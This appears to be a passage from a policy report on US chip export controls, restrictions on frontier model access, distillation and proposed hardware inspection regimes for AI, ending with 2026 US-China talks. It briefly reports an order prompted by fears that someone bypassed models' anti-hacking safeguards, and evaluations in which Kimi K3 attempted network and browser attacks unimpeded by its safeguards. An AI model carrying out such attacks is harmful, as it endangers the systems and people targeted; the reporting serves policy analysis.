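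Harder tests show larger differences. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers such as Chrome. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so with about 20 of the flaws (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

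In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. On the browser test, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall, up from 24 percent for the previous best open-weight model.

The institutes' overall score for Kimi K3 is uncertain because it rests on that one browser test. The institutes also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Those safeguards would restrict an ordinary customer, whereas Kimi K3's own did not stop it from attempting attacks. For someone planning a break-in, the practical gap may therefore be smaller than the measured gap.

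### What a tenth of the computing costs in time

The lag is short partly because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. Suppose a leader reaches some capability today, and a follower has one-tenth as much computing. If the computing needed for that capability falls by a factor of *e* every year, the follower catches up after *t* years, when eᵗ = 10. In other words:

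t = log 10 ÷ log e

If efficiency triples every year, the follower achieves a tenfold gain without extra chips in t = log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1 years. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, t is about 1.3 years.

This assumes that the follower learns of each improvement as soon as the leader does, that its chips, data and engineers are otherwise just as good, and that its computing power stays constant. If its computing power instead grows fourfold a year, the amount it has rises while the amount it needs falls, and e in the formula becomes 4 × e.

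| Yearly gain in efficiency | Follower's computing stays the same | Follower's computing grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 0.9 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 0.7 years |

The rates are illustrative, and real efficiency gains are hard to measure, but the example shows why no fixed capability stays out of reach for long. It also shows why a follower that reaches a fixed capability still hasn't caught up with the leader, who has the same efficiency improvements and ten times the computing to use them on. When the follower gets there after 2.1 years, the leader can do what would have taken ten times its original computing, even if it has bought no more chips. As long as the ratio between them stays at ten and their computing grows at a steady rate, the lag also stays about the same.

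IFP estimated that a sixteenfold advantage in training computing should put American models about 13 months ahead. By the same formula, that would mean efficiency and computing together were improving about thirteenfold a year, close to the twelvefold rate (three times four) in the first row of the table.

Chinese laboratories are only about half that far behind. IFP attributes the difference to "adversarial distillation", which CNAS (2026) defines as extracting a model's capabilities at scale through unauthorised access. In ordinary distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. Many companies do this with their own models or with permission. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* quotes Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, as saying it detected more than 16 million exchanges through about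 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By this account, the Chinese company MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them.

Distillation probably explains some of the missing six and a half months, but IFP calculated distillation's share by subtraction, so that share would also include anything else that helps Chinese laboratories, such as published research or good engineers. China's embassy has called the accusations against Moonshot unfounded, and the American companies making such accusations compete with the laboratories they accuse.

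*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) made the strongest early case for efficiency. Gupta and colleagues studied Hunyuan-Large, which the Chinese company Tencent had trained on H20 chips, which it could then buy legally. Tencent used only part of the model for each word, stored numbers with fewer digits and spread the work over many chips. The model matched the best open models of the time, and Gupta and colleagues concluded that limits on hardware were futile.

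That conclusion was too strong. Tencent had matched other open models, not the best closed ones. Gupta and colleagues also put the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, but by Nvidia's figures its peak arithmetic speed is only about 15 percent of the H100's. The lower figure makes Tencent's achievement look more impressive, but the company would have needed far more H20s than H100s to do the same work. American laboratories could also use the same methods on better chips.

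### Restricting the models themselves

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unless it obtained a licence. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, officials feared that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. The order also applied to foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to tell its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

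The Commerce Department had reversed the ban on Fable 5 by 1 July, less than three weeks after it began, though the administration had meanwhile restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well. In November the remote-access rule removed the only general licence requirement for exporting model weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists that requirement among the parts of the diffusion rule that were removed. The United States therefore ended the year with detailed rules for chips but no comparable general rule for models.

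Models should in one respect be easier to deny than the encryption programs of the 1990s, because a company can let customers use a model without giving them a copy. Fable 5's customers send questions to Anthropic's computers, so the company can cut off their access in an afternoon. Nobody can do this with an open-weight model, because users can download it and run it themselves. Before it ended, the June order reminded foreign customers of this difference.

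Graylin and Rosenwasser say competitors responded at once. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and a Japanese laboratory advertised one "without the risk of export controls". None of them could have built a model in a day or two, so the order could have affected only the timing and the advertising. Customers were worried, though, and even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers abroad to consider open-weight models.

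Most countries have few alternatives to the United States and China for advanced AI. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of building a leading model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power for such work. They advise smaller states to negotiate guaranteed access, run models on their own computers and keep open-weight models as insurance, though many of those models would be Chinese.

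### Do the controls bind?

Supporters of the chip controls argue that China is close behind because it still gets American chips and copies American models. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says Chinese laboratories have kept up through talent, loopholes and distillation. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese rivals, but much of the evidence on computing supports its view. Huawei's output is small, and ByteDance and Alibaba tried to obtain 1.12 million chips abroad, which they would be unlikely to do if they had a good Chinese substitute.

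This argument also assumes that the leaks can be closed. Washington could close the Johor data centres to Chinese tenants fairly quickly if it wanted to. In early November, before the rule came out, Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials expressed concern. But the Commerce Department took a long time to issue the rule, and its critics accuse it of stalling action on Megaspeed. WilmerHale notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, a sign of disagreement inside the government. The controls on Pakistan's centrifuges had also suffered because the United States had other priorities.

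Opponents of denial think it creates the competitor it is meant to prevent. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of restrictions pushed China to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry and give its models away. They cite OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, where Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. But OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and its figures leave out the much larger number of people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

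They also say the gap in capability has narrowed. It has since 2022, when China had nothing comparable to ChatGPT, but the current lag of 6.5 months is close to the seven-month average since 2023. The efficiency example would predict a steady lag if China's share of the world's computing had stayed roughly constant.

The shortage of memory and advanced equipment weakens the argument that denying China chips speeds up substitution. If Huawei can already sell every AI chip it can make, banning Nvidia's chips doesn't increase Huawei's output this year. It does make a future market more certain for Chinese manufacturers, which may matter a good deal by 2030. But Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200 even after Washington had allowed them, so selling China more chips might not slow its drive for self-sufficiency.

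The case for substitution is stronger for models and for the ways people use them. Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese industry, told Congress that scarce computing and capital have helped turn Chinese companies towards efficient models, wide adoption and AI for physical machines. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) warns that because open models need less computing to deploy, Chinese factories can adopt them widely and collect industrial data that nobody else has. Limits on computing for training would do little to stop that.

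After four years, the chip controls have held better than the American limits on computers did in the 1990s. They have kept China's share of the world's best computing small, though China has got around them, mainly through rented and diverted chips. Whether that counts as success depends on how much a lead of about six months is worth. Sullivan's aim was the largest possible lead, with no minimum. Six months might be useful to a government that wants time to test a dangerous capability before others have it, but keeping the capability from China altogether would take more than chip controls.

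## Conditional access and inspection for AI, 2025–2026

By late 2026 the United States was selling some AI chips to China under licence and letting partner countries build large data centres with American chips on stated terms. These terms restrict who may use the chips and forbid military use, but they don't limit how powerful a model the buyer may train, and only the American side checks compliance.

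### The terms of sale

The Bureau of Industry and Security made H200 sales to China possible in January 2026, under several conditions. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance before they go to China. Nvidia may ship China at most half the amount it sells to American customers, and must certify that those customers won't face shortages. The Chinese buyer must show that its security is adequate, screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and keep the chips out of military work.

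The volume limit protects American customers from shortages at least as much as it protects national security. The government also profits from the trade through a 25 percent tariff on the H200, collected when chips made in Taiwan enter the United States for testing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites the tariff as a sign of how erratic American policy has become.

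Few Chinese companies have taken up the offer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could license, and that there had been "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed the low orders to China building up its own chip industry.

Partner countries get better chips in exchange for closer checks. Under a programme the Bureau created in 2024, an approved foreign data centre can receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The operator must name its customers, meet rules on physical and computer security, report to the Bureau and let American officials visit. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each,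 subject to security and reporting requirements. The abandoned diffusion rule would have given each country as a whole a basic quota of about 13,000.

These are a seller's checks, meant to establish that the goods are in the right place and in the right hands. The American nuclear supply agreements of 1955 worked similarly. Under mutual inspection, the states would check each other's compliance with an agreed limit, or an international body would check both, so the leading state would have to accept visits too. The United States has accepted no such visits in return for selling chips. Its own checks are weakest in China, where American officials need the commerce ministry's cooperation to visit a buyer.

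### What inspectors could check

A chip's location is fairly easy to check from a distance. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware and returns it. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Singapore gets its answer in 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres, which is consistent with a data centre in Johor. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is far away, because ordinary network delays could explain it.

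*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 such mechanisms, cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could run these location checks for less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already contains secure hardware that could sign its responses to them. In April 2026 Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations. This would still be a seller's check, though an international body could use the same method.

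A data centre's size is hard to hide, because the building draws a lot of power and gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect. It is harder to establish what it is used for, because training a model can look much like simulating the weather to an inspector who sees only the electricity meter. Cloud companies record which chips each customer uses and for how long, mostly for billing. Researchers have trained software on data of this kind to recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

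An inspector could also check a training run afterwards. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with a list of the data used in between, and register a short code for each copy that would reveal any later change to it. The inspector would pick a few intervals at random, repeat those parts of the training on a computer both sides trusted, and see whether the results matched the saved copies. As with nuclear accounts, this can only verify what the developer has declared.

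### One hardware proposal, step by step

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose sealing a second, smaller processor into the same enclosure as each AI chip. This "guarantee processor" would monitor the data and instructions going in and out. Their plan, written for the British research agency ARIA, would work roughly like this:

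1. Governments agree on a design. They could adapt an existing security chip or develop a new one together. Two rival blocs could also each supply a processor for every device, which would lock if the two disagreed.
2. A factory makes the processors while representatives of each bloc watch. Someone other than the manufacturer tests them.
3. Inspectors take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, and examine them in detail, including by trying to break into them.
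4. An international body registers the chips. Each buyer gets a random selection, so nobody can arrange to buy a batch that an accomplice has doctored.
5. Once installed, the guarantee processor counts the computing its chip does and signs the totals. If someone breaks into the enclosure, it erases its secret keys and may disable the chip permanently.
6. Intelligence agencies look for secret factories and for stockpiles of chips without the extra processor.

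If inspectors sample a fraction *p* of devices and a cheat has doctored *n* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one doctored device is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.001, that chance is about 1 percent for ten doctored devices, 63 percent for 1,000 and over 99 percent for 5,000, though the inspectors would still have to notice the tampering. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against secretly training a large model, which takes thousands of chips, but a poor one against theft, since Aarne and Petrie think one compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

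Much of this does not exist yet. The table gives Ansari's ratings of the main parts and of some simpler checks.

| Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Usable now | Take a lot of staff and can't be continuous |
| Power and billing records | Usable now | Power is a crude measure; billing records miss privately owned chips |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Secure ways of identifying each chip need more work |
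| Location checks by response time | Near-term | Someone might fake the answers |
| Tamper-resistant meter inside the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Proof of how a developer trained a model | Needs research | Not yet provably secure |
| Guarantee processor | Needs research | Nobody has built one or tested it against physical attack |
| Training that starts only when several governments approve | Speculative | No prototype |

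The H100 has counters that record how many operations it performs, but engineers designed them to find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's basic software could interfere with them.

Ansari thinks the hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable. A government with a specialised laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be prohibitively expensive, and an inspector might find the traces. Nuclear inspectors' seals work on the same principle. He worries more about a government planting a flaw at the factory, which would affect every chip made there.

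Time is a bigger problem. Ansari cites estimates that the on-chip mechanisms will take 18 months to four years to develop, and that enough data centres will take another four years to install them. Governments could insist on such hardware while chipmaking is concentrated in a few countries, which he expects to last until between 2032 and 2036. The ratings and dates are one researcher's judgement based on published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret.

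### Could inspectors verify limits on research?

Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips, so an agreement that limited only computing power would gradually lose its effect. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check compliance with a ban on some kinds of AI research. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence.

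Scher's most discouraging evidence comes from an earlier study of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 applies only above 758 H100s.

Some techniques that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a secret project would eventually want more chips. Inspectors could therefore check the code for every large training run on declared computers for unfamiliar methods. This wouldn't stop the secret research, but it would make the results harder to use.

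Scher lists 28 measures, five of which he says are not strictly verification. He considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find hidden projects. His model for paying informants is a US financial regulator that gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For known AI companies he prefers automated checks of code, which could alert an inspector without exposing everything else.

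Secret data centres remain the hardest problem, and AI may make it worse. A hidden project currently needs scarce human experts, any of whom might reveal it. If AI systems learn to do most of the research, such a project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model.

### Two designs for an agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using access to chips as the reward for accepting inspection. Each country would regulate its own AI companies, requiring them to report large training runs, protect their models from theft and share the results of safety tests. An International AI Agency would monitor these national systems and help spread the benefits of AI, a double role like the IAEA's. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that met the agency's standards could import the best chips. Governments would start by giving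 each chip an identity number, then track its movements and carry out random audits, and only later add special hardware.

Belfield argues that AI chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. But an offer of conditional access is worth little to a country that can get good chips anyway. Ansari quotes Belfield as calling diversion "relatively small and insignificant", but Epoch AI's later estimate of smuggling into China suggests otherwise. Belfield's design is better suited to countries that have neither their own chip industry nor China's smuggling networks.

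In *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article, Daley (2026) describes a more modest bargain between the United States and China. Each would declare any training run above an agreed amount of computing and let the other monitor it, but neither would have to stop training. AI companies and data-centre operators would keep records that showed any tampering. A joint secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and could ask for limited access to a site if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow. Each side would give up some secrecy in return for fewer surprises, but neither would transfer technology to the other.

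Daley offers this as a way to think through verification problems and says it is not ready to put into practice. He doubts that the side in the lead would agree if it believed a short lead could become permanent, because warning its rival would help the rival respond.

Even governments that want inspections could fail to agree on them. Fear of spying makes a state restrict what inspectors see, which increases doubt about its compliance. Opponents at home then use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis can make this worse, since software that detects a forbidden training run may also work out a company's research schedule from the same records. Daley's example is the test-ban talks of 1963, when Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, though neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty they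 signed that year did not cover underground tests, which would have required inspections.

### Would China comply?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to cheat on an AI arms control treaty. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they argue that American companies would obey the treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. They also argue that any slowdown would help China, since it is behind. They want the United States to deny China chips, cloud access, software and expertise as broadly as possible.

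Distrust of China is a good reason to reject an agreement based on promises, but a much weaker one to reject an agreement based on inspection, which exists because governments expect rivals to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg argue that inspection can't work because the same model can write a legal brief and plan a fraud. That is a strong objection to checking how people use AI, but a weaker one to Daley's plan, which would count chips and large training runs. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely wrote the section of their article containing this argument. The section cites no technical work on inspection to support it.

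Their historical examples point to a different weakness of inspection, which is that governments may not act on the violations they know about. Other governments knew that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles and didn't act. Inspectors could likewise detect an undeclared training run and achieve nothing if neither government was prepared to respond. Denial has the same weakness, and Dodge and Hochberg admit that the United States doesn't police its existing chip controls rigorously.

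### Is AI too different from uranium?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons to distrust the nuclear comparison. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. It has no ingredient as easy to withhold as enriched uranium or plutonium. Its value also rises gradually, whereas even one crude bomb changes a country's position. The article recommends standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization instead.

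The third difference, the lack of a clear threshold, is the most awkward for treaty drafters. Nuclear inspectors know roughly how much plutonium a first bomb takes, but no amount of computing marks a similar change in what AI can do, and any limit would need regular revision. If value rises gradually, however, a small violation gains the cheater less. That makes imperfect inspection more tolerable, unless a future breakthrough gives its owner a lasting advantage, which the article says is possible.

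Advanced chips are scarce and countable, but they aren't radioactive, so border guards can't detect them as they might plutonium, and anyone can copy a finished model. Standards bodies avoid these difficulties because they mostly deal with countries that want to cooperate, so they would have little to offer two governments that each suspect the other of racing ahead in secret.

### Are chips worth bargaining with?

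Chatham House, a British research institute, doubts that chip controls give Washington much bargaining power, because smugglers evade them, developers manage with fewer chips, and spreading AI through an economy may matter more than having the best model. It favors adding controls on cloud access and model use, coordinated among allies.

An export control that doesn't block all access can still be useful in a negotiation if the other side would make concessions to have it lifted. Large orders from ByteDance and Alibaba showed that Chinese companies value American chips. But the Chinese government, which discouraged purchases of the H200, would have to accept inspectors. Washington has also weakened its position by offering the H200 without asking for any limits on Chinese AI. It would now have to offer better chips or threaten to withdraw the H200, which Beijing says it can do without.

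### The dialogue with China

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to start a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said it would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

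Bessent gave more detail in November, more than a week before the Shenzhen meeting. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The incident channel would let either side warn the other promptly, which is useful in an emergency, but it relies on the country that had the accident to report it.

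Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His wording varied between "any military decisions" and "major military actions", and the narrower version could leave a great deal uncovered. In 2024 President Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new pledge is broader, but it is very hard to verify, because an attack looks much the same from outside whether an officer or a computer ordered it.

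As officials have described them, neither the September agreement nor the Shenzhen pledge includes inspection. The exchange on testing models comes closest to preparing for it. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and that diplomats later built the scientists' work into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI would need something similar on a much shorter schedule.

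The politics were less promising. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control and that two Chinese ministries objected to the new American rule on remote access. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved, and the two presidents planned to meet again in Miami in December.
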